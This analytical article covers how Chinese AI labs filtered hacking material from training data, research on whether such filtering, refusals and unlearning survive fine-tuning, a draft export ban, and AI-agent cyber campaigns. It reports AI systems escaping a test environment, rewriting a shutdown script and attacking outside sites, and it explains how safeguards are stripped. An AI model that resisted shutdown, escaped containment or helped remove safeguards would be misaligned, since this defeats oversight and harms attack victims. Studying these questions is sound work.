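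Developers can also cut out single words or passages. "Virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on the sentence, and an otherwise harmless article on how programs use memory may contain one paragraph on taking control of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens (words or parts of words) using the text before and after each one. They then either kept the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical skill, filtering tokens reduced the model's biology skill less than removing whole documents did.

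The developer sorts practice tasks by what the automatic score rewards. A task kept by mistake may do more harm than a page kept by mistake, because the model attempts the task repeatedly and earns points each time it succeeds. This is a guess. The experiments described here all filtered text, so they provide little evidence about the half of Moonshot's cuts that concerned reinforcement learning.

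Finally, the developer trains a second model on the unfiltered material and compares the two. Both need the same amount of training, or the filtered model might be worse just because it was trained less. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models on some documents twice, to bring every model's training to 550 billion tokens.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a developer has a million pages, 2,000 of which teach readers to build exploits. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (The numbers are invented.)

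| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages that teach exploits | 1,900 | 100 |
| 998,000 other pages | 9,980 | 988,020 |

The classifier sounds accurate, yet five out of six pages it removes are harmless, simply because harmless pages are so much more common.

The 100 exploit pages that slip through have a disproportionate effect. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games but withheld all or most of the lessons on how to respond to a check. Models that had kept 3% of those lessons later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had kept none. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of mistakes by mislabelling some tokens on purpose. Even a few extra errors weakened the filter a lot when the labels were good, but further errors made less difference when the labels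 were already bad.

Leaving out the 9,980 harmless pages hurts ordinary users and, in security, especially defenders, who write about attacks in the same words as attackers. Refusals already have this problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of those containing words like "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests that meant the same without them. A user can rephrase a question that was mistakenly refused, but that doesn't help if the model never learned the answer.

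A stricter filter misses less of the unwanted material but removes more of the harmless material. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if it removes far more than it needs to, because a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what is left. But their stricter filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### Why filtering should last longer than refusals

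Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the underlying skill in its weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, which suggests he is exaggerating only slightly.

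Researchers have also tried unlearning, which is extra training meant to erase a skill from a finished model, but it has mostly hidden the skill instead. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo such methods. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics. In their tests, it wore off even when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, so a company adapting the model to its own documents could undo the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning didn't change their filtered models.

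Filtering is supposed to do better because it stops the skill from forming. *Deep Ignorance* is still the main evidence for this in language models of some size. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

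The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, token filtering left a model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, but declined other questions no more often.

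### How cheaply the missing skill comes back

Training on three hundred million tokens takes little computing by today's standards. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that one fine-tuning run of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for somebody who already had suitable data.

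O'Brien and colleagues expected good data, rather than computing power, to be the main obstacle to restoring a missing skill. They pointed out that the biology datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. I doubt that the need for good data protects a model against hackers as well as it does against would-be bioweapon makers.

Security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of the flaws they exploit, and Moonshot found such material in its general training data without looking for it.

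Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The models got worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but stayed as good as before on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins almost completely restored the skill and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case.

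In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. That is far less than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, partly, it seems, because the tests differ. *DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical writing, which can improve quickly as a model picks up vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested for specific facts.

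Glarou and Jaggi also trained the model, at regular intervals, to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the amount of text needed to catch up about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, with little damage to general ability. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. None of the three Chinese labs is known to use it.

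Nobody knows how these results carry over to K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of the experiments. The trends don't even agree. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. (The protein models all had the same amount of training whatever their size, which may explain the difference.)

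Moonshot also started filtering at a later stage of training than these researchers did. It filtered mid-training and reinforcement learning, but has not reported filtering the earlier pre-training. Marosi and Antal found that chess models never trained on check needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which could already exploit some flaws, so it is probably more like the models that had once learned the skill.

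The most direct test would be to fine-tune K3.1 Pro for hacking, under secure conditions, and see how good it gets. OpenAI did this with its open model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. Its researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, but it still did worse than o3, a closed model the company already offered. That result is no longer evidence of what open models can do, but the test is still a good one. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 was a less complete test, because removing refusals shows what a model can already do but not what it could learn. No one appears to have published a fine-tuning test of K3.1 Pro.

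### Does hacking skill grow out of general skill?

A deeper objection to filtering is that much of the skill may not come from security material. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what a program will do with strange input, and find out why its last attempt failed. Good programmers do all of this every day. In the library example, a model that can explain why the page needs an access check can also explain what happens without one.

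General training can carry over to situations it left out, as Marosi and Antal found with chess models. A player whose king is in check must deal with the threat at once. The researchers trained some models only on games in which no check occurs, then tested them on positions with a check. These models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games. Models with normal training did so in 68–71%.

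So the models had learned to tell good moves from bad ones without a single example of the situation. They were much weaker on the rule itself. A related model, which had seen replies to check but never trained on them, put about half of its probability on moves that would be legal only if the king were safe. When the researchers restored the missing training, such models reached the target level with less than 1% of the training a new model needed, or 3–7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. An invented rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much training as the real one, which shows that the models already knew most of what the real rule required and weren't just quick learners.

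Marosi and Antal describe the effect of a filter with a short formula:

odds with the filter / odds without it = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

The odds here are the odds of making a legal reply to check in chess. In the formula, f is the share of the skill's own examples that the filter leaves in, and τ (tau) is how much the rest of the training contributes compared with those examples. With a tenth of the examples left and a τ of 0.15, which the researchers measured early in training, the odds fall to about 22% of their normal value. Later in training, τ drops to about 0.015 and the odds fall to about 11% of normal. The formula fitted the results for chess and a test on country capitals well, but the researchers had to adjust it for other skills.

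This explains how filtering can look stronger in better models and still be easier to undo. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens as both improve, but the filtered model also keeps learning things the missing skill depends on, so it needs fewer examples to learn the rest. Beyond a certain point in training, each time a normally trained model's odds of success rose 2.7-fold, the training needed to restore the skill fell about tenfold for chess and web text, and about fourfold for strings that describe molecules.

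Their experiment closest to hacking involved Rust, a programming language. They removed 97% of the Rust documents from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. When asked to write short Rust functions, the filtered model produced code that compiled (the computer accepted it as valid Rust) 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of the original amount, it reached 37%, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. Training on another 13% takes a modest amount of computing power for a small research model but an enormous amount for a model like K3.1 Pro. Very little of that text was Rust, however, so the result is better evidence of how well the skill recovers than of the least training needed to recover it.

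The evidence from hacking itself is weaker. K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement over K3 after the cuts, but K3 already had some hacking skill that better general skills could build on. Moonshot also traced part of the improvement to the security material, which suggests that general training doesn't explain all of it.

In the *ExploitGym* (2026) benchmark, agents have to turn a given flaw into a working attack, but they often succeeded by exploiting a different one. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its successes (about 43%) and Mythos Preview in 69 (about 31%). That looks more like reasoning about code than reciting a known exploit. The result doesn't show where the models learned to reason that way, and both may have had plenty of security training.

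O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rude or toxic language. Building exploits fits neither description well. Part of it is precise knowledge, such as how to get around a particular browser's protections, which a filter can plausibly keep out, but the rest is programming. Rathi and Radford note that classifiers recognise text about a subject, not the text that makes a model good at it. A clear explanation of how programs arrange their memory may teach a model more about exploits than a dozen news stories about hackers, and no lab that wants its model to program well will remove it.

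Experiments on cyber data could settle some of this, but there are few. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a closely related one. Its method stores what a model learns from sensitive fields in separate modules that the developer can switch off, rather than removing the material from training. Cybersecurity is one of the four fields, which also include virology. But the models have only about 800 million parameters, and the cyber material consists of research papers on security, networks and operating systems, which is quite different from practice at carrying out attacks.

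### Giving the model what it never learned

A model can also use information that it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination they tried worked when a model had both the passage and further training on the subject.

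They add that this may not help an attacker much, since anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. This argument is more convincing for factual questions than for hacking. A program that can read about an exploit, adapt it and try it on thousands of machines is a greater threat to a badly protected server than a person who has read about the exploit. An agent with internet access can look up the descriptions of exploits that its developer left out of training, and K3.1 Pro has the general coding skill to use them.

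The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive material. Alibaba could in principle offer Qwen4-Max to security firms this way without training a second model. Moonshot can't restrict access like this for downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy controls what material is fed into it.

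### Was Kimi K3 an accidental experiment?

K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks in July, so it should have been better at hacking if that skill came automatically with general ability. The Decoder's explanation for the gap depends on the accusation that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. If it was, its training data was in effect filtered by accident, and its weak hacking results would suggest that exploit skill can be separated from general ability.

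According to Caixin Global (2026), the American government has since made the accusation in more detail, alleging that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. China rejected the claims, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Even if the claims are true, they don't show how much of K3's training came from Claude, or that the missing hacking answers made the difference.

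Two other facts count against the explanation. First, K3 was also far behind in mathematics, as The Decoder itself noted when Moonshot released the weights, and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. K3 may have been weaker at all kinds of hard problems than its benchmark scores suggested. Second, the American agencies also accused Z.AI of distillation, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.3 built browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. If learning from Claude left a gap in hacking skills, Z.AI must have used another source to fill it within weeks.

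K3's gap was also short-lived. According to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on the same browser benchmark three months later, even though the company had deliberately left security material out of its training. So even if The Decoder is right about the cause, this kind of gap is temporary.

### A good balance between cost and effectiveness?

Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI thinks filtering balances cost and effectiveness well, but he told Ding and Anderson that it is "not perfect". The research supports him on cost, as long as the lab is training a new model anyway. Sorting the data is cheap compared with training on it, and small models trained on filtered data have lost little general ability. To apply filtering from the start to an existing model, a lab would have to pay for the model's whole training again, which may be why Moonshot worked on the later stages. No one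 has measured how much filtering would hinder defenders.

How well leaving material out works depends on whether the attacker can retrain the model. Someone who uses K3.1 Pro as downloaded gets a somewhat weaker tool than Moonshot could have released, but someone who can retrain it may recover much of the difference. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the $50 estimate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would become about $700 for one with 95 billion active parameters, like Alibaba's largest open Qwen model. The real price would be higher, because a model that size needs many expensive chips working together and people who know how to run them.

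Restoring the skill may also take more than training on text. The experiments mostly restored knowledge and short answers, but a working browser exploit takes a long series of steps. Moonshot's models got better at such work through very large-scale reinforcement learning, which few criminal groups could afford. This is the best reason to think that filtering out practice tasks would delay the skill's return for longer than the medical and biological results suggest, but nobody outside the labs has tested it.

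Li's judgment is therefore fair, but it fits some versions of the method better than others. A lab that filters data from the start of pre-training and also removes the practice tasks can expect a real delay with few drawbacks. Moonshot made its cuts late, when its model already had some of the skill, so they are probably easier to undo.

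## Did the proposed export ban cause the changes?

Ding and Anderson wrote that the labs were releasing models with weaker hacking abilities "following" the government's proposal. The dates confirm that order, but they would for any model a Chinese company released after 16 October. The draft caused the changes only if Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba would have trained or released their models differently without it. It is unlikely to have caused Moonshot's cuts unless the company knew what was in the draft well before the public did.

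### Eight days were too few

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 24 October. The ministries published the draft ban eight days before the second release. To make its cuts in response, Moonshot would have had to find the security material, remove it, repeat the affected mid-training and reinforcement learning, and test the result against an unfiltered version in those eight days. That isn't plausible for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor. The News International also reports that the security material was discovered during the model's development.

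The argument from timing is weaker for the later releases. Tencent had 19 days and Alibaba had 31. Neither could have trained a large model from scratch in that time, but either could have dropped some exercises from the final round of reinforcement learning or strengthened the model's refusals. Alibaba could have decided as late as the morning of the launch to keep its weights private.

Even Moonshot had time to change what it told the public. It could have filtered its data for its own reasons, then featured the filtering prominently in its launch post because officials had just shown an interest in hacking tools. In that case, the proposed ban would explain why Moonshot publicized the cuts, but not why it made them.

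The release date of K3.1 Pro's weights also shows no sign that Moonshot was reacting to the proposed ban. ChinaTalk had pointed out that companies had a reason to publish their largest models quickly, before the rules became final. But Moonshot scheduled the weights for 11 days after the launch, the same interval it had promised for K3 in July.

### Some companies knew before the public

The publication date matters less if the labs had already seen the proposals. The commerce ministry says the proposals went through a long review before publication. In the Q&A that IT之家 reprinted, the ministry says research institutes and industry bodies assessed the proposed entries in depth and major companies gave their opinions.

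etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a report by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted the AI industry's leading firms. The account also quoted Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Dacheng law firm in Beijing, who compared the published text with a first draft from a few months earlier. They said officials had kept adjusting the criteria for some AI entries as the industry developed, and had taken up several of the companies' concerns and suggestions.

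So a draft existed months before October, and at least some people outside the government knew its contents. A lab that saw it in July would have had time to filter its training data. This is the best argument that the planned ban influenced the models, and the short gap between publication and launch doesn't weaken it.

Whether the proposed ban caused the changes depends on which companies officials consulted and whether the first draft covered hacking, and nobody has established either. Neither the ministry nor the state-media account named the companies. Alibaba and Tencent are obvious candidates and Moonshot is a likely one, but that is a guess. The lawyers described entries that changed repeatedly, so the ban on malicious code could have been there from the start or been added in September.

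The labs may also have influenced the proposal. If they told officials that they could train a model to find flaws without training it to exploit them, that would help explain why the ministries proposed a licence for tools that discover vulnerabilities and a ban on tools for attack. There is no report of such a conversation. But when companies comment on drafts for months, the rules can come to resemble what the companies already do, so the resemblance alone can't show who influenced whom.

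### What would a lab gain by cutting?

On the likelier reading of the draft, the proposed ban did little to cause the changes, because it wouldn't cover general-purpose models. K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max would need a licence for some kinds of export because of their size, but a developer that published its weights would get the licence automatically. A model's hacking ability wouldn't affect either rule.

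One small exception is that a lower hacking score could spare a smaller model such as Hy4 from needing a licence. A model can also become restricted by ranking in the world's top ten for a specialised ability, which might include hacking. But Hy4 could still be restricted because of another ranking, and Tencent had promised to publish the weights anyway.

The skills the labs say they cut aren't quite the ones in the ban, either. The entry the ministry singles out covers generating malicious code and rewriting it to escape detection. Moonshot removed vulnerability research and measured how well its model exploited flaws. A model that is poor at exploits might still write a program that encrypts a hospital's files, then rewrite it until security software no longer recognises it, because much of that is ordinary programming. Tencent lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration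 testing, but not malware. The cuts more closely match another proposed ban, on AI-assisted cyberattack, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal list separately.

Two of the labs also worked on dangers that the draft's main AI entries don't cover. Tencent tested whether Hy4 could help with harmful biological experiments, and Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max to be safer on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. A general worry about misuse would explain both this work and the cyber cuts, whereas the proposed export ban would explain only the cuts.

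A company might still have made the cuts as a precaution, since officials could read the ban more broadly and apply it to a general model with strong hacking skill. This explanation makes some sense for Tencent, which still had weights to publish. It fits Moonshot less well, because K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting flaws, and the company compared it with the world's best closed models, a standard unrelated to Chinese law.

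On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered with the ministry under the new rules and completed the open release and overseas licensing of their models. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval, although the temporary rule only requires a filing. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company had to make its models worse at hacking first.

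The names of the registered models aren't public, but DeepSeek's case would be especially informative if its registration covered V4.1-Flash. That model solved slightly more of Moonshot's exploitation tasks than the released K3.1 Pro did, so a Chinese lab would have registered a model at least as good at exploits within a week of the draft. Even so, a company that can register a model today may still worry about what it will be allowed to export next year.

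### What the companies said

All three companies described their changes as safety measures, and none mentioned the draft in the statements that news organisations have reported. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of what any model can do in hacking. Tencent said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities and was "committed to a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release", as Sunil and Baptista reported. In the statement that ABC Color quoted, Alibaba described what it filtered and what its experts concluded, but didn't explain why it decided to do this now.

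The labs' silence about the draft is weak evidence that it didn't cause the changes. A company with customers abroad has little reason to say publicly that it altered a product to suit Beijing. But Chinese companies often like to show officials that they are following policy, and mentioning the draft would have been an easy way to do that.

The fullest explanation came from Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, at a symposium of the Hong Kong Academy of Sciences a few days after Tencent released Hy4. He said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* reports that he then called on all Chinese companies, and any company that releases open models, to take these problems seriously. He expected biology to be harder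 to control than hacking, because useful and dangerous research are harder to tell apart in biology.

According to the Russian business site Inc., Yao prefers a mix of open and closed models, partly because defenders benefit from open weights. A company can't recall weights once it publishes them, so it has to deal with dangerous skills before release. That is a reason to filter training data with or without an export rule. Yao was also defending a product his employer had just launched.

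DeepSeek gave similar reasons a month later for a stricter release policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December the company published a 12-page summary of how it manages the most serious risks. DeepSeek will now require a second approval before it publishes the weights of a model already approved for its online service. It will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and leading closed ones, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that if a model reaches or passes the frontier in a dangerous field, the company may withhold the weights unless its analysis shows a margin of safety.

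DeepSeek said it based its limits mainly on the judgment of safety experts and on international discussion. It also drew on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group that works on AI safety in China. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. That result probably doesn't explain the policy, which is 12 pages long and may have taken more than a week to write. The draft export ban is probably a similarly weak explanation for K3.1 Pro.

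### Trouble with Kimi K3

Moonshot had its own safety problems to address. In July, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. In August, K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and researchers said this showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls, according to Ding and Anderson. Moonshot still had about three months after the July finding, and about two after the August incident, to change its next model.

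After testers found that K3 didn't refuse, Moonshot cut training data, making K3's successor somewhat less skilled. This is a reasonable response to criticism of an open-weight model's safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove refusals. But Moonshot hasn't said that the criticism prompted the change.

In its own technical account, Moonshot says it noticed K3.1 Pro's exploitation skill rising during training. That is a simpler possible trigger for the cuts than the proposed ban, and it would have been reason enough to act shortly before the planned release of the weights. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro might also have overtaken the closed models that Moonshot used as its limit.

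### Attacks, customers and American pressure

Every lab had reasons besides the proposed ban to worry about hacking. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own models had attacked outside websites, and in October the security company CrowdStrike linked a DeepSeek model to attacks in 14 countries. Reuters mentioned these fears in its reports on Moonshot's and Tencent's announcements. American companies, which China's export rules don't bind, were also restricting their most capable cyber models. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview months before the Chinese ministries published anything. Fear of misuse can therefore lead a lab to limit hacking ability without pressure from Beijing, although the American labs mostly restricted access, while the Chinese labs changed the training.

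Moonshot also had foreign business to protect. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026), the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, the delivery company DoorDash gave some simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and the AI lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot's financial adviser put the company's annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million in May. A company that lets a Chinese model work on its code would presumably prefer one whose maker has tried to limit its use in cyberattacks.

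American officials were making that kind of business harder to keep. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios, besides making his distillation accusation, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under American export controls. Reducing a model's hacking skill doesn't address either accusation. It might help with a third complaint, that Chinese open models are a danger to everyone, and American customers could cite it to their security departments. This motive is believable, but the evidence shows only that Moonshot had something to gain. Nobody has reported that the company lost a customer over K3's hacking ability or promised one a safer model.

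### Other signals from the Chinese government

The draft was one of many signs in 2026 that Beijing wanted companies to take AI risks more seriously. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that the vice minister of justice promised in May to speed up work on a broad AI law. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that three government bodies published a policy on AI agents that month. The policy named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and required developers to be able to detect and stop improper behaviour. Officials also began drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

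The warnings became more specific in September. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which nearly describes the summer's incidents. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated list of risks and recommended safeguards.

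All of this came before the draft, and most of it early enough to affect K3.1 Pro. But several of these warnings were about models that act on their own. The labs' cuts mainly limit what a person can do with a model, so the cuts are at best a partial response. Chen's article is more closely connected to what Tencent and Alibaba kept, because a government that fears attacks on its infrastructure will want models that find and repair flaws.

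The official statement closest to what the labs did came too late to have prompted their cuts. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI model. Bloomberg described this as a plan to build in security during development, which filtering training data does. SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that developers should also disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But Moonshot had announced its cuts ten days before Wang spoke, and Tencent released Hy4 the day after. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the agency also promised to keep encouraging open AI until 2030, so the agency gave labs no reason to stop publishing weights.

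At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI risks and communicating about incidents. On 23 October, the day before Moonshot's announcement, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to work on common rules, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A Chinese open model that helped hackers attack American companies would be embarrassing under such an arrangement, but a general agreement to talk doesn't specify which exercises a lab should delete.

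### Alibaba's weights are a separate question

Alibaba usually keeps its best models closed, so its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was not necessarily a response to the draft. It also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, as The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported. A reader could easily take both the Qwen4-Max decision and the cuts as responses to the draft, because Ding and Anderson mentioned the decision immediately after describing the cuts.

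The draft would also give Alibaba little reason to keep the weights private, since publishing them would mean less paperwork abroad. Alibaba's interest in selling access to the model better explains that choice.

### Does Beijing want to prevent misuse or keep an advantage?

Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing wants to balance international business with strategic control. As Chinese models catch up with American ones in cybersecurity, he said, "Beijing increasingly views these capabilities as strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls". The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

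Some evidence supports Li. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argued that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong, which fits a ban proposed just as Chinese models were closing the gap. The ministry also says it will take technologies off the Catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting an advantage but less for preventing harm, since an outdated attack tool still works against a hospital with outdated software. (The ministry was describing the whole Catalogue, so it may not intend to treat hacking tools this way.)

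Officials may also want first access to the vulnerabilities that models find. Z.AI had published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 identified, which the company said were already public. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.AI later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. This could mean that the state values such findings, or only that Z.AI was following China's existing disclosure rules.

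The two aims can coexist. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property is related to national security. The same ban can also keep a weapon from both criminals and rival states.

But Li was explaining why Beijing might want the ban, not why the labs cut their models' abilities, and his reading is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban caused the cuts. A government that valued hacking skill would want Chinese labs to develop it and keep it in China. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba say they left the relevant material out of training, which weakens the skill for users in China as well as abroad. A lab serving the government's strategic aim would probably keep a stronger version for Chinese customers or the state. Moonshot trained an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for comparison, but there are no reports that anyone outside the company has used it.

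### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A few facts would do more to settle the matter than further argument about dates.

| Evidence | Would suggest that the planned ban mattered | Would suggest other causes |
|---|---|---|
| When each lab began filtering | After officials showed it a draft | Before it had seen any draft |
| The early draft | A ban that clearly covered general models with strong hacking skill | No entry on hacking, or one limited to malware tools |
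| Labs that officials didn't consult | No similar cuts | Similar cuts at about the same time |
| Online services in and outside China | Full hacking ability for Chinese customers only | The same reduced ability everywhere |
| Behaviour after the final rules, if they exempt general models | Labs stop filtering | Labs continue |

The companies and ministries hold most of the records for the first three rows. Outsiders could start checking the fourth now by giving the same exploitation tasks to a lab's Chinese and foreign services. They would have to compare two online services rather than a service with a downloaded model, because even a lab concerned only about misuse might keep a stronger model behind its own filters. They would also have to allow for refusal settings that differ by country. The last row can't be checked until the final Catalogue is published, and even then a lab might keep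 filtering because it had already built the filter.

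## What do the changes mean for attackers and defenders?

The labs' cuts to their models' hacking skills have made little difference to attackers so far. The attacks that security companies and governments described this autumn relied mostly on persistence and careless victims, and attackers can still run the open models released before the cuts.

### What DeepSeek's model did for Vapor Panda

On 29 October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda was using AI to break into organisations. The group combined DeepSeek and a second commercial model with a program called ARTEX, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Since 17 October, it had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and telecoms companies, according to Kapko's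 *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026).

ARTEX is a harness, or software that connects a model to tools. It gives the model a command line, keeps a shared record of what its agents discover, and divides an intrusion into tasks for them. Its documentation suggests it can work with models from several makers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

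In the attacks that Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes, a person picked the targets, set the goals and gave new instructions at important points, while the model decided which commands to run. In the library example, the person would name the library and ask for its members' records. The model would then look for pages open to the internet, try a leaked staff password, and try something else if that failed.

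The main gain was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that attackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX can exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. In an attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of mail-server data. The data contained keys that nobody seems to have changed since, and the agent used them to read people's mail.

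CrowdStrike told Kapko that the group had compromised about 70% of its targets, or roughly 140, but this includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. It confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in.

Such a campaign can be very cheap. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Anthropic's Opus models, at the prices UK AISI calculated for its simulated networks and assuming a full-length run there used 100 million tokens. An attacker with 200 targets may therefore prefer a cheap, competent model to the best one.

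It is unclear which DeepSeek model Vapor Panda used, or whether the group ran downloaded weights or paid for an online service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, the company could in principle have spotted the attacks and closed the account. Filtering the training data matters most if the group ran its own copy.

Other attackers work in similar ways. The security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, in which Chinese-speaking attackers broke in by hand and then let an AI agent take over. The agent took three to four days to gain control of the network's main administrator accounts. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Some of that rise may be because the company got better at recognising them.

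The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and malware development, according to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the attackers had used, but it said DeepSeek's models were popular.

### Leaked passwords need no exploit

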